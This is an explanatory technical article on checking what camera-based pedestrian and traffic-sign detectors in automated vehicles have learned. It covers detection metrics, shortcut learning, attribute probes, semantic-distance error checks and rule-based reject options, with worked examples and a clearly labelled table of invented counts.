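# Using learned visual attributes to check what a vehicle's camera-based detector has learned before deployment

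## What attribute outputs are, and three questions they can answer

A camera-based object detector is the software in an automated vehicle that finds pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs in camera images. It is a neural network that learns from many thousands of labelled pictures rather than following rules written by an engineer, so reading its code does not reveal which features of a pedestrian it responds to. Attributes offer a partial solution. An attribute is a property or part of an object that a person can see and name, such as a wheel, a red rim or a raised arm. Before a vehicle goes on the road, reviewers can use attributes to check whether its detector responds to the objects themselves or to something that tends to accompany them.

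When a parked car hides everything below a pedestrian's chest, detectors miss that person far more often than their overall scores suggest. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from street scenes in 31 European cities. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed only 5.6% of them, but its miss rate was 6.4 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. Any given joint is hidden in about 40% of these pedestrians, which implies a miss rate of roughly 3% when the ankle is visible and close to 10% when it is hidden. The average miss rate across all eight detectors was 22.5%. It was 21 points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, but less than 5 points higher when an eye, ear or nose was hidden.

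### How engineers score a detector

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with an object class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers discard the boxes that score below a threshold they choose, then compare the rest with the "ground truth", the boxes that human annotators drew.

The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box round a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Khoshkdahan and colleagues follow the common rule that an IoU of 0.5 is enough for a match, so these boxes match. If the detector's box were 15 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be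 2,500/5,500, or about 0.45, and the match would fail. That would count as two errors for one pedestrian, a false positive (a reported object that is not there) for the box and a false negative (a real object that the detector did not report) for the person.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that get a matching box, and the miss rate is the share that don't. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector reports 90 boxes, 80 of which match, precision is 80/90, or 89%, recall is 80%, and the miss rate is 20%. All three figures depend on the confidence threshold. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector in the same comparison, missed 5.9% of pedestrians when every box counted and 62% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. Researchers often combine precision and recall at many thresholds into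 one number, average precision. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) changed the backgrounds of everyday photographs and found that average precision can hide a large loss of recall.

All these measures weigh every object equally, which is a weakness for safety. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the car supplier Bosch, points out that a nearby object usually matters more to the car than a distant one, and that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one. It mentions wheelchair users, who appear less often in street images than people on foot. If one pedestrian in 500 in a test set uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses all of them loses only 0.2 percentage points of recall, which nobody would notice in the total.

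### Attributes and where the idea comes from

The attributes in use today largely go back to object recognition work from 2009. That year, *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues) proposed that a recognition system should describe objects as well as name them. Its 64 attributes included parts ("has leg", "has wheel"), shapes ("is cylindrical") and materials ("is furry"). Driving calls for a different list. *CAR* (Metwaly, Kim and colleagues, 2021) added attributes to Cityscapes, a well-known German-led set of street images. Each pedestrian has ten, including age (adult or child), activity (standing, walking, riding and so on) and how much of the person is visible, in five steps. Visibility is a property of the view, not the person, but it counts as an attribute because the definition requires only that a reviewer can name and check it.

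An attribute output is a score, such as "leg, 0.93", that indicates whether an attribute is present. The detector or a model attached to it produces the score. Many papers call attributes "concepts".

The other paper from 2009, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling's *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognise kinds of animal with no training images, a task now called zero-shot recognition. Its dataset contained over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, with a table that linked the animals to 85 attributes. The paper's best-known method, direct attribute prediction, first trains a separate classifier for each attribute. To score each candidate class for a new image, it takes the probability of every attribute value that the class calls for, divides it by how common that value is among the training classes, and multiplies the results.

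A two-attribute example shows the arithmetic. The classifiers give an image a 0.9 probability of stripes and 0.8 of hooves, and 20% of the training classes have stripes and 40% have hooves. A zebra has both, so "zebra" scores (0.9/0.2) × (0.8/0.4) = 9. A tiger has stripes but no hooves, so "tiger" scores (0.9/0.2) × (0.2/0.6) = 1.5. The system therefore labels the image "zebra", even though its training images included no zebras.

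*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a broad comparison of methods, included this method mainly for its historical importance and noted that later approaches are much better at recognising new classes. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) returned to it in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* because a safety check needs attributes that people can read, and the later methods had replaced these with learned features that people cannot interpret.

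In direct attribute prediction, the class is computed only from the attributes, so a wrong class can always be traced to attribute scores. This doesn't hold for a detector with an added attribute output, because its class score need not depend on the attributes. It may give "pedestrian, 0.95" and "leg, 0.93" for the same box even though the legs contributed nothing to the 0.95.

### Visible, readable, used

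Asking whether a detector has learned about legs combines three questions. Are the pedestrian's legs visible in the image? Can a reviewer tell from the detector's activations that legs are present? Does the detector's decision to report a pedestrian depend on the legs?

Visibility is a fact about the picture, so an annotator can judge it, or a separate model can estimate it, without running the detector. But when Farhadi and colleagues independently labelled the same objects, they agreed with one another on only 84.3% of attribute labels. Finer attributes also need a rule. Khoshkdahan and colleagues worked out each pedestrian's stance from the positions of hips, knees and ankles, and counted a knee as bent beyond 12 degrees. They concede that such a rule can miss a joint bent towards or away from the camera. An apparent error in an attribute output may therefore be an error in the label.

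Readability concerns the detector's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. To test it, a reviewer leaves the detector unchanged, collects its activations for a few thousand pedestrians, some with legs in view and some without, and trains a small model, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does well on pedestrians outside its training set, that layer carries information that can be used to tell whether legs are in view. That information may not be about legs, though. A car bonnet across the lower half of the box is a strong sign that the legs are hidden, so a probe could score highly by detecting bonnets alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, warns of this kind of stand-in and adds that later layers may never use the property the probe recovered. *Causality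 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this gap in a small image model that counts shapes. An attribute output that engineers train alongside the boxes has the same limits as a probe. A correct "leg" score shows that the network can supply the answer, but not that the pedestrian score depends on it.

Testing whether the detector depends on a person's legs requires an intervention. Someone has to change only the legs, by painting them out of the image or altering the activations that represent them, and then check whether the detector's box disappears or its confidence falls. A careful test also needs a control, because painting out the legs removes a large part of the person, and the detector might do just as badly after losing an equal area of torso.

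By this standard, the finding about hidden ankles is only suggestive. The eight detectors may well rely on legs, but people whose ankles are hidden also tend to be more hidden overall, which by itself reduces detection. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), a smaller study of 820 pedestrians and three detectors, found that performance declined as more of the person was hidden, whether or not the head was visible. The contrast with heads is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues count a joint as hidden even when the person's own body hides it. Someone walking away from the car therefore has hidden eyes and a hidden nose even if everything else is in plain sight. Distance is a less likely explanation, because the pattern remained when they kept only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels.

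The matching rule could also add to the gap. If an annotator draws the box around the whole body, including the hidden legs, and the detector boxes only the visible upper 45%, the IoU is 0.45 and the pedestrian counts as missed, even though the detector found the person.

### Shortcuts, and why the usual test set does not reveal them

A detector that depends on the wrong thing has usually learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images stands on a pavement, pavement is good evidence of a pedestrian, and the training procedure does not favour using the pedestrian's legs over using the pavement.

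Attribute classifiers can learn shortcuts too, which makes their outputs less reliable as a check. Farhadi and colleagues describe a "wheel" classifier trained on cars, buses, trains and motorbikes. Every wheel in those images has metal around it, so the classifier may learn "metallic" instead and fail on a wooden carriage. In their main dataset, the correlation between the true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71. In a second dataset, which they built from other kinds of object, it was only 0.17, yet the predictions of classifiers trained on the first dataset still correlated at 0.56. The classifiers had carried over the association from their training images. When the researchers restricted training to features that separate, for instance, cars with visible wheels from cars without, the correlation between predictions fell to 0.28.

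They expected this repair to bring no benefit on test images from the first dataset, for the same reason that ordinary testing misses the shortcut. Developers commonly draw training and test images from the same source, assuming, as Abrecht and colleagues describe, that both sets are independent samples of one fixed distribution. A shortcut that works in the training images then works equally often in the test images. If the association between legs and pavement is perfect, no test image can distinguish a detector that uses legs from one that uses pavement. If it holds 98% of the time, only 2% of the images can distinguish them, and these barely affect the average result. The failure appears only under domain shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on.

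Crash tests on real cars offer a parallel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US dresses the dummies in its standard pedestrian test in black shirts and blue trousers. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), it changed the clothes. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5, driven at 25 mph in the dark, did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs like those road workers wear. The Honda had earlier been rated "advanced" in the institute's night-time evaluation. The trial shows that a good result can depend heavily on the clothes used in the test. It does not prove that the cars' detectors had learned a shortcut, because it tested the whole braking system rather than a camera detector alone, and the institute does not know why the two cars failed.

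### Before release and on the road

Attribute checks can run before a system is released or while the vehicle drives. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, lists these as separate uses, "interpretable validation" and "interpretable monitoring". Before release, reviewers have time and labelled images, and they can paint out legs or alter activations and run the detector again. A runtime monitor checks the detector's outputs during driving, so it has no ground truth and must finish before the result is out of date. Brunner and colleagues built a runtime monitor for a traffic-sign classifier that rejects a prediction when the attributes fit no sign in the rule book.

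Attribute outputs attached to boxes exist only where the detector has reported a box, so a monitor that relies on them can flag a possible false positive but cannot detect a missed pedestrian. But a reviewer with labelled images can count the missed pedestrians and look for what they have in common.

The results of a review feed into a safety argument, also called a safety case, which uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For automated driving, that use is defined by a stated range of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, called the operational design domain. The safety argument covers the whole driving system, and a detector's test results form part of its evidence. Abrecht and colleagues argue that average scores alone cannot supply that evidence.

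## Traffic signs checked by colour, shape and symbol

Traffic signs are the easiest objects to check by attribute because regulations fix what each one looks like. A German speed limit sign, for example, is round and has a red rim and a number. If a network labels an image "speed limit" while its activations indicate a blue triangle, something has gone wrong. Brunner and colleagues built a simple check on this idea. Their network is a classifier that names the sign in a small picture of a single sign. Unlike a detector, it draws no boxes and cannot overlook a sign.

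The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset of 43 classes with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The network has six convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer, and it classifies 99.27% of the test signs correctly. The check has to find the remaining errors, about 92, without knowing the right answers, as it would on the road.

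### From activations to a description

The researchers first described every sign using five groups of attributes: shape (5 values), colour (4), crossed out or not (2), pictogram (29) and number (9). Each sign has exactly one value from each group. "Speed limit 60", for instance, is "round, red, not crossed out, number, 60". The prototype of a class is its description written as a vector with 49 positions, with a 1 in the five that apply and a 0 in the other 44.

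They then left the classifier unchanged and collected the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image. If f is the list of activations for one image and s is the prototype of the sign it shows, they looked for a matrix W that brings Wf as close as possible to s across the training set. The fitting method, called a semantic autoencoder, also requires the transpose of W to turn the attribute scores back into activations, and it takes seconds to run. Each attribute score is a weighted sum of activations, so W amounts to a set of 49 probes.

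For a new image, the check takes the highest-scoring value in each group and searches the prototypes for the resulting description. The groups allow 5 × 4 × 2 × 29 × 9 = 10,440 descriptions, of which at most 43 belong to a sign. Muddled activations will therefore often produce a description that matches no prototype, and the system then discards the prediction.

The classifier sometimes labelled the German "end of no overtaking" sign as "no overtaking". The "no overtaking" sign has a red rim and two cars, while the "end of no overtaking" sign shows the cars crossed out and has no red. The attribute read-out was "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number", which matches no sign in the table, so the check rejected the prediction. The incorrect "red" also gave the researchers a lead. The misread images had red fringes from chromatic aberration, a lens fault that separates colours at edges, and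 such fringes were largely absent from the training images. Brunner and colleagues call this the likely cause and suggest adding similar images to the training set.

### Semantic distance

Keeping only the top value in each group throws information away. A colour group with 0.51 for red and 0.49 for blue gives the same result as one with 1 and 0. The researchers therefore also measured how far the whole vector of attribute scores lies from the prototype of the class that the classifier chose:

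d = 1 − cos(predicted vector, class prototype)

The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles.

In an idealised case, the read-out has a score of 1 for one value in each group and 0 for the rest. Both vectors then have length √5, and their dot product is the number of matching groups. The distance d is therefore 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 with one wrong group and 0.4 with two. If the other four groups match but the right colour and a wrong one score 0.5 each, d is about 0.05. With idealised scores, the "no overtaking" read-out would be 0.2 from both signs, because it has the colour of one and the crossing-out of the other.

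The distance also catches a mismatch that the simple check misses. If the classifier's label is "speed limit 30" but the read-out perfectly describes "speed limit 80", the lookup finds nothing wrong because the description is valid. The read-out's distance from the "speed limit 30" prototype is 0.2, however, which reveals the mismatch.

Brunner and colleagues compared semantic distance with three other ways to spot errors. Monte-Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly, 100 times in this study, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the most similar training images. Softmax gives the classifier's confidence score. For each method, they varied the rejection threshold across its range and compared the share of errors caught with the share of correct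 predictions rejected.

Monte-Carlo dropout ranked first, with semantic distance close behind and nearest-neighbour distance slightly lower. Softmax did very well at first but failed on the last few errors because it gave them the maximum confidence. The order of semantic distance and nearest-neighbour distance is uncertain, because the test set contained only about 92 errors and the researchers left out the retraining that the inventors of nearest-neighbour distance recommend. The saving in computation is more certain, since semantic distance needs one run of the network and Monte-Carlo dropout needed 100.

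### Signs that differ by one attribute

Brunner and colleagues liken their scheme to an error-detecting code, in which most corrupted messages are recognisably invalid. Such a code fails when two valid messages are too similar. The eight speed limits in the benchmark differ only in their number, so misreading the number turns one valid description into another. If the class label comes from the same faulty activations, it matches the wrong description, d is close to 0, and the check misses the error.

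Designers can look for these weak points before they train anything. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) did this for the same benchmark in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*. They described its signs with 43 attributes, trained a separate network for each attribute, and derived the class from the networks' outputs. Their system is therefore a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that computes the class from predicted attributes alone. They also counted the attributes on which each pair of signs differs.

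"Yield" differed from most triangular warning signs by one attribute, the symbol in the middle. If the bicycle network missed its symbol, a cyclist warning would be read as "yield", which could be dangerous. The yield sign's triangle points down and the others point up, so the researchers split "triangular" into "points up" and "points down". The signs then differed by three attributes, these two and the symbol. "Pedestrians" and "children crossing" still differ by one, but the researchers considered that confusion unlikely to affect safety.

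### Attributes trained together with the class

In *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020) trained the attribute outputs and the classifier at the same time, again on the German benchmark. Their network predicts colours after the second convolutional layer, shapes after the third, and numbers and symbols after the fourth, because deeper layers hold more complex features.

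The main question in their study is whether the class should depend on the attributes or the attributes on the class. Probability theory allows either order. The joint probability of a class and a set of attributes, given an image, can be written in two ways:

p(class, attributes | image) = p(class | image) × p(attributes | class, image)

p(class, attributes | image) = p(attributes | image) × p(class | attributes, image)

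Each formula leads to a different network. Kronenberger and Haselhoff built two versions of each, with and without dependencies among the attributes. They added a fifth network that predicts class and attributes separately. Even where the class depends on the attributes, the network can still use the image features, so these are not concept bottleneck models.

The network outputs its most probable class and attributes, and a fixed rule then accepts or rejects the predicted class. Some attributes are necessary for a class, such as an 8 for "speed limit 80", and others are sufficient, such as a bicycle symbol for "bicycle lane". The system lists every class whose conditions the attributes meet, and it accepts the prediction only if the list contains the predicted class and no other. In one example, the predicted class was "speed limit 80" but the attributes included the 0 and not the 8, so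 the list was empty and the system rejected the prediction. In another, the attributes included both a bicycle and the symbol for an uneven road, which fit two signs, so the system rejected that prediction too.

| Network | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on accepted images | Images rejected | Errors caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and attributes separate | 92.34% | 98.14% | 15.05% | 79% |
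| Attributes depend on class | 90.75% | 95.33% | 12.64% | 56% |
| Attributes depend on class and on one another | 92.03% | 95.29% | 10.15% | 47% |
| Class depends on attributes | 98.04% | 99.35% | 11.72% | 71% |
| Class depends on attributes, which depend on one another | 97.86% | 99.27% | 10.22% | 69% |

The last column follows from the other three. The rule caught the largest share of errors when the network predicted class and attributes separately, and the smallest when it predicted the attributes from the class. This is expected because attributes derived from a wrong label tend to fit that label.

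A plain classifier without attributes reached 92.20% accuracy, so making the class depend on the attributes raised accuracy by almost six points. Some of the gain may come from the networks' larger size, since those with attributes have 4.6 to 4.8 million parameters and the plain classifier has 290,000. Kronenberger and Haselhoff credit both the attributes and the extra parameters.

The rule also rejects many correct predictions. With the most accurate network, it rejects the predictions for about 117 of every 1,000 signs, and only about 14 of those are errors. Errors would probably make up an even smaller share of the rejections for a classifier as good as the one in the 2019 study, which makes fewer than 8 errors per 1,000 signs.

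The paper also reports how often the attributes are right, which is 88.28% of the time for the most accurate network. For each of the five networks, this accuracy and the rejection rate add up to exactly 100%, so they look like one measurement reported twice. The attribute accuracy is therefore probably not independent evidence that the attributes are correct.

### Which pixels the classifier depends on

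Hacker and Seewig's 2023 monitor for traffic sign recognition includes a direct test of which parts of the image a prediction depends on. As Kuznietsov and colleagues describe it, the monitor makes an occlusion heatmap by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the classifier's output changes. It then calculates the Euclidean distance between this heatmap and one stored for the sign category. A large distance means that the prediction depends on an unusual part of the image. The evaluation took place in simulation.

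Covering a patch is an intervention, but the heatmap shows only which locations mattered. A heatmap centred on the rim does not show whether the rim's colour or its shape mattered. The method is also slow, because covering a 48 × 48 pixel image with 8 × 8 pixel patches takes 36 extra runs. If the classifier has learned to recognise a sign by its background, the stored heatmap will contain the same dependence, so the comparison will find nothing unusual. An engineer who looks at the stored heatmaps before release could still notice this dependence.

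### When the attribute labels come from the class

The 2019 study assigned attribute labels by class without checking each training image, so the projection could learn to rely on the background. The table assigned "red" to every image of a stop sign, however faded or dark the sign was. The projection therefore learned to associate "red" with anything in the last hidden layer that the red classes have in common. If every stop sign in the training set stood in front of a hedge, the hedge would predict "octagonal" just as well as the eight corners do, because no other sign in the benchmark is octagonal.

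Attributes that many classes share are less likely to be confused with the background. A hedge behind the stop signs would be a poor cue for "red", since most red signs would have other backgrounds. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) demonstrated this effect with photographs of birds, pasting each species onto its own type of background for training and changing the backgrounds for testing. Models that predicted attributes before species relied less on the background than standard models did, because several species share each attribute. Traffic sign symbols get little of this protection, because with 29 pictogram values for 43 classes, at least 15 of the values must each belong to only one class.

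The last hidden layer poses a more basic problem. The 43 class scores and the attribute scores are both weighted sums of its activations, so the projection could produce a "red" score by adding up the class scores of all the red signs. The attributes would then match the label whenever the classifier was clearly right, but they would add no information to the class scores. The fitted projection does not necessarily work this way, but checking it against labels taken from the class cannot rule this out.

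Such a projection could still detect errors, because class scores spread over several signs would produce a blurred description, but it would be poor evidence that the network had learned colour as a separate property. This also leaves some doubt about the "no overtaking" case, where "red" may reflect the colour fringes or just some remaining support for other red signs. Adding red fringes to correctly classified "end of no overtaking" signs would test the colour-fringe explanation by showing whether the "red" score rises and the label changes.

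One remedy is to break the link between attribute and class in the training images. In the German benchmark, "priority road" is the only square sign with yellow as its main colour, so an output meant to detect squares could end up responding to yellow instead. To prevent this, Kronenberger and Haselhoff generated artificial square signs in other colours. Artificial signs made up about 39% of their data.

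In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted a shortcut. They pasted a small coloured rectangle, different for each class, into the benchmark's images and trained five kinds of network on the result. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The shortcut's effect differed between networks. On the original images, a vision transformer scored 0.132, compared with 0.917 after normal training, while a convolutional network called M3 scored 0.989 and was unaffected.

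They also added probes for colour, shape and symbol, trained on artificial images, and wrote rules such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign". They searched for tiny changes to an image that would make the network break a rule, and retrained it on the altered images. The vision transformer recovered to 0.939. Retraining it on images altered only to push it towards a wrong class brought it to 0.926, and retraining it on images altered to make it follow the rules more closely brought it to 0.925, so most of the recovery did not depend on attacking the rules.

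More usefully for a reviewer, Dankworth and colleagues found that rule compliance (the share of cases in which a network's outputs satisfy the rules) can be high even when the network relies on the shortcut. A rule of the form "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" fails only when the outputs include "red" and "octagonal" but not "stop sign". If a network recognises stop signs by the rectangle and the probes never find red or octagonal, the rule always holds. A reviewer who counts broken rules therefore also needs to count how often the "if" part was true.

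Another remedy is to label each image separately. *SignReasoner* (2026) used a large model that handles both images and text to draft descriptions of the colours, shapes and patterns in 5,000 sign images from vehicle cameras, and people then reviewed the descriptions. These labels can record that a particular sign is faded or partly hidden, but they can also contain mistakes. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds some labelling mistakes with a classifier that judges whether a sign is "embedded" or stands on its own, which a table of sign classes can't show. The classifier's precision and recall were both 0.99, and the study used it to correct human labels where the camera's perspective had made a separate sign look embedded.

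Letting the network find its own attributes avoids labelling but makes shortcuts more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a network whose attributes, found from dashboard camera images, mostly reflected the background and left out red lights.

### Objects without a rule-book description

Some signs have no complete description to check against. One example in *SignReasoner* is a blue direction sign with a white crossroads and the names of three roads. A table could list "blue" and "crossroads", but not every combination of road names.

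In a vehicle, the classifier will also receive some images that contain no sign, because the detector that finds signs for it will produce false positives. Habibi Aghdam, Jahani Heravi and Puig pointed out in 2015 that sign classifiers force such images into one of the sign classes. An attribute rule could reject them for having no valid description. The German benchmark cannot be used to test how well this works, because all its images are of signs.

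No rule book defines what most other road users look like. Brunner and colleagues chose traffic signs partly because sensible attributes would be hard to define for the handwritten digits and everyday objects on which researchers usually test confidence scores. Kronenberger and Haselhoff note that members of one class can differ greatly while different classes look alike. Both are true of pedestrians, since a long coat may hide a person's legs and a shop-window dummy may have legs like a person's.

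Requiring every pedestrian to have a visible left ankle would also wrongly reject about 40% of those in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' street scenes, including many whom detectors are already most likely to miss. Accepting any one of several body parts would reject fewer people, but it would also let through the dummy and a face on an advertising poster.

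## Pedestrian and vehicle attributes predicted beside the bounding box

A network can learn to describe pedestrians from labelled examples, even though no written rules define what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers add outputs to the detector that score attributes such as "walking" or "carrying a bag" for each bounding box. For every pedestrian in a test set, a reviewer can then check whether the detector found the person and whether it recognised the clearly visible attributes.

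### One backbone, several heads

Most of a detector's layers belong to its backbone, which turns the image into a grid of activations. Smaller groups of layers, called heads, turn those activations into outputs. One head produces the boxes and classes, and an added head produces the attribute scores. Neither head receives the other's results, so they share only the backbone.

During training, each output has a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the annotator's label. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of these losses:

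L = λ_box L_box + λ_class L_class + λ_1 L_1 + … + λ_K L_K

L_1 to L_K are the losses for K attributes, and each λ is a weight. For a yes-or-no attribute, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer. A "leg" score of 0.93 gives a loss of 0.07 if the annotator saw a leg and 2.66 if not. With a weight of 0.15, these losses add 0.01 or 0.40 to the sum.

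The "leg" loss adjusts the layers that produce the "leg" score and the backbone beneath them. All the losses adjust the backbone together, so adding attributes also changes the activations the detector uses to compute its boxes.

### A detector that describes pedestrians

Mordan, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting 32 Pedestrian Attributes for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector of this kind. They used JAAD, a dataset of 323 videos filmed from vehicles, which supplied about 75,600 images. The 32 attributes include the bounding box itself, which leaves 31 descriptions:

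| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Intention (2) | Whether the person intends to cross, and the time until crossing |
| Behaviour (10) | Crossing now, looking at the vehicle, walking, direction of motion, four body orientations, group size, reaction |
| Appearance (19) | Age, gender, six attributes for bags, five for clothing, cap, hood, sunglasses, phone, pushchair or cart, other object |

None of the 31 attributes is a body part. "Clothes below the knee" comes closest, so a reviewer who wants to check for legs would have to add labels for them. The list also omits umbrellas, hand gestures and bicycles, among others, because JAAD has too few examples. A reviewer would want to check umbrellas because they change a person's outline.

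The network divides an image 961 pixels wide and 369 high into a grid of 121 × 47 cells, each about 8 pixels across. For each cell, it outputs a confidence that the cell belongs to a pedestrian, an arrow to that person's centre, the height and width of the bounding box, and a value for each attribute. A separate step keeps the cells with a confidence above 0.2 and groups those whose arrows point to the same place, so that each group becomes one detected pedestrian.

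The attribute score is computed from an average over the cells in the group, weighted by confidence. For example, if a group has two cells with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 and "walking" values of 2 and −1, the average is (0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 1)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 1.25, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.78. Because attribute scores depend partly on the detector's own confidence, they are not an independent check on the detector.

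The attribute scores depend heavily on the measure used. On the validation images, average precision was 67.3% for finding pedestrians but only 28.9% for "walking". This measure treats walking and non-walking pedestrians as separate classes, so a missed person also counts against the attribute. On the test set, Mordan and colleagues instead evaluated the attribute on annotated pedestrians, half of them walking, and "walking" reached 88.8%, where random scores would give about 50%. But when no detection matched a pedestrian, they filled in the attribute's most common value from the training set. A missed pedestrian could therefore count as a correct attribute prediction, which would invalidate a comparison between detections and attributes.

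### Vehicles, and attributes that need context

The Cityscapes Attributes Recognition dataset (CAR), whose ten pedestrian attributes appeared earlier, also covers vehicles and has labels for more than 32,000 objects. Each category has its own attributes, each with a fixed set of possible values. In *GlideNet*, Metwaly, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a new attribute model on CAR and on a dataset of general photographs. They reported a gain of more than 5% over earlier methods in recall averaged over attributes.

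GlideNet cannot check a detector, though, because it receives the object's exact outline and category as inputs. Its results concern what is visible in the picture. The category also determines which attributes the model predicts, so the model cannot output an attribute that would contradict the category. If the input wrongly labels a lamp post as a pedestrian, the model will describe it with pedestrian attributes.

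Its design does help a reviewer choose attributes. One part of the network uses only the object's own pixels, while two others take in its surroundings and the whole scene. Metwaly and colleagues explain that "towing" cannot be recognised without seeing the other vehicle, and that a car may look dark red because of its paint or because it is in shade. The surroundings are legitimate evidence for such attributes, so a reviewer looking for shortcuts learns more from attributes that lie within the object, such as a wheel.

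The 2020 detector and the 2021 dataset are now mainly of historical interest. For body parts, the street scenes that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used in 2025 are a better starting point because they include labels for the visibility of individual joints. Labelling has also become easier to automate. A model could draft descriptions of pedestrians for people to correct, as in *SignReasoner*. The corrections would matter because a model that infers "walking" from a zebra crossing, rather than from the pedestrian, would introduce that shortcut into the labels.

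### Comparing detections with attributes

Suppose engineers have trained a detector that outputs a "leg" score. The reviewer selects test pedestrians whose legs annotators marked as visible, since a low score is correct for anyone whose legs are hidden. The reviewer then uses a separate set of images to choose the score above which legs count as recognised. For each selected pedestrian, the detector either detects or misses the person, and either recognises the legs or does not.

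If the detector finds the person and recognises the legs, that is only weak evidence that it has learned what pedestrians look like, because it may not have used the legs to find the person.

A correct detection without recognised legs is worth investigating. The detector may have found the person by the head and torso, which is harmless, or by the pavement, which is a shortcut. The "leg" output may also be unreliable, or the annotator may have made a mistake. Looking at the images will settle some of these cases, and painting out the suspected cue will settle more.

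When the detector misses a person whose legs it recognised, the backbone may have captured the useful information and a later step may have lost it. The confidence may have fallen just below the threshold, or the box may have been too small to match the annotation. In Mordan and colleagues' design, the cause could be the grouping step, which requires at least ten cells. Ten cells cover about 640 square pixels, equivalent to a figure 16 pixels wide and 40 high, so the system drops anyone smaller regardless of their attribute values. Adjusting that step might help more than collecting new training images.

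A missed pedestrian has no detected box, so the reviewer has to read the attribute values from the cells inside the annotator's box. Mordan and colleagues trained the attribute outputs only on cells inside pedestrians' boxes, so an output may also be high on an empty road. The reviewer should therefore check the same output in similar boxes without a person, and count the legs as recognised only if the output is clearly higher on the pedestrian.

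If the detector misses both the person and the legs, the backbone may not have picked up the person at all, perhaps because of darkness, distance or an unusual posture. More training images of such people, or a higher-resolution camera, could help.

Engineers can sort false positives in the same way. If a box on a tree trunk has a high "leg" score, that suggests the network mistook the trunk for a leg, while a low score suggests that something else triggered the detection. The score on a tree trunk has a clear meaning only if training included background objects labelled as having no legs.

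Some errors deserve attention before others. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) points out that confusing a tree with a pole may not matter, while confusing a person with a pole may be critical.

### An example with invented counts

The following counts are invented. A test set contains 1,000 pedestrians with visible legs, and the reviewer has also noted where each one stands.

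| Position | Legs recognised? | Pedestrians | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Yes | 600 | 580 | 20 |
| Pavement | No | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Carriageway | Yes | 240 | 230 | 10 |
| Carriageway | No | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Of the 1,000 people, the detector finds 900 and the "leg" output fails on 160. If the two failures were unrelated, about 16 of the 100 missed pedestrians would also have unrecognised legs. The actual number is 70, so the failures tend to occur together. That alone doesn't show that the detector needs to recognise legs to find a pedestrian, because distance or darkness could cause both failures.

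Among people whose legs the network recognised, the detector found 97% of those on the pavement and 96% of those on the carriageway. Among people whose legs the network did not recognise, the detector found 80% of those on the pavement but only 17% of those on the carriageway. The smallest group had only 60 people, but so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the detector can use either legs or pavement and fails when it has neither. If so, it would be least reliable for people standing in the road, where a miss is most dangerous.

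A less worrying explanation is that the 60 people on the carriageway may have been further away or in poorer light than the 100 on the pavement. The reviewer should compare people of similar size and brightness and, if the gap remains, replace the pavement in the images and run the detector again. The table narrows the search from a thousand images to those showing the 80 people whom the detector found on the pavement without recognising their legs.

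### When the two heads use different features

In the detector of Mordan and colleagues, each head is a single layer, so before the final conversion to a probability, each score is a weighted sum of the same activations. The weights can differ completely. Take a simplified backbone with two activations, p for pavement and l for legs, each either 0 or 1:

pedestrian score = 5 × p + 0 × l

leg score = 0 × p + 5 × l

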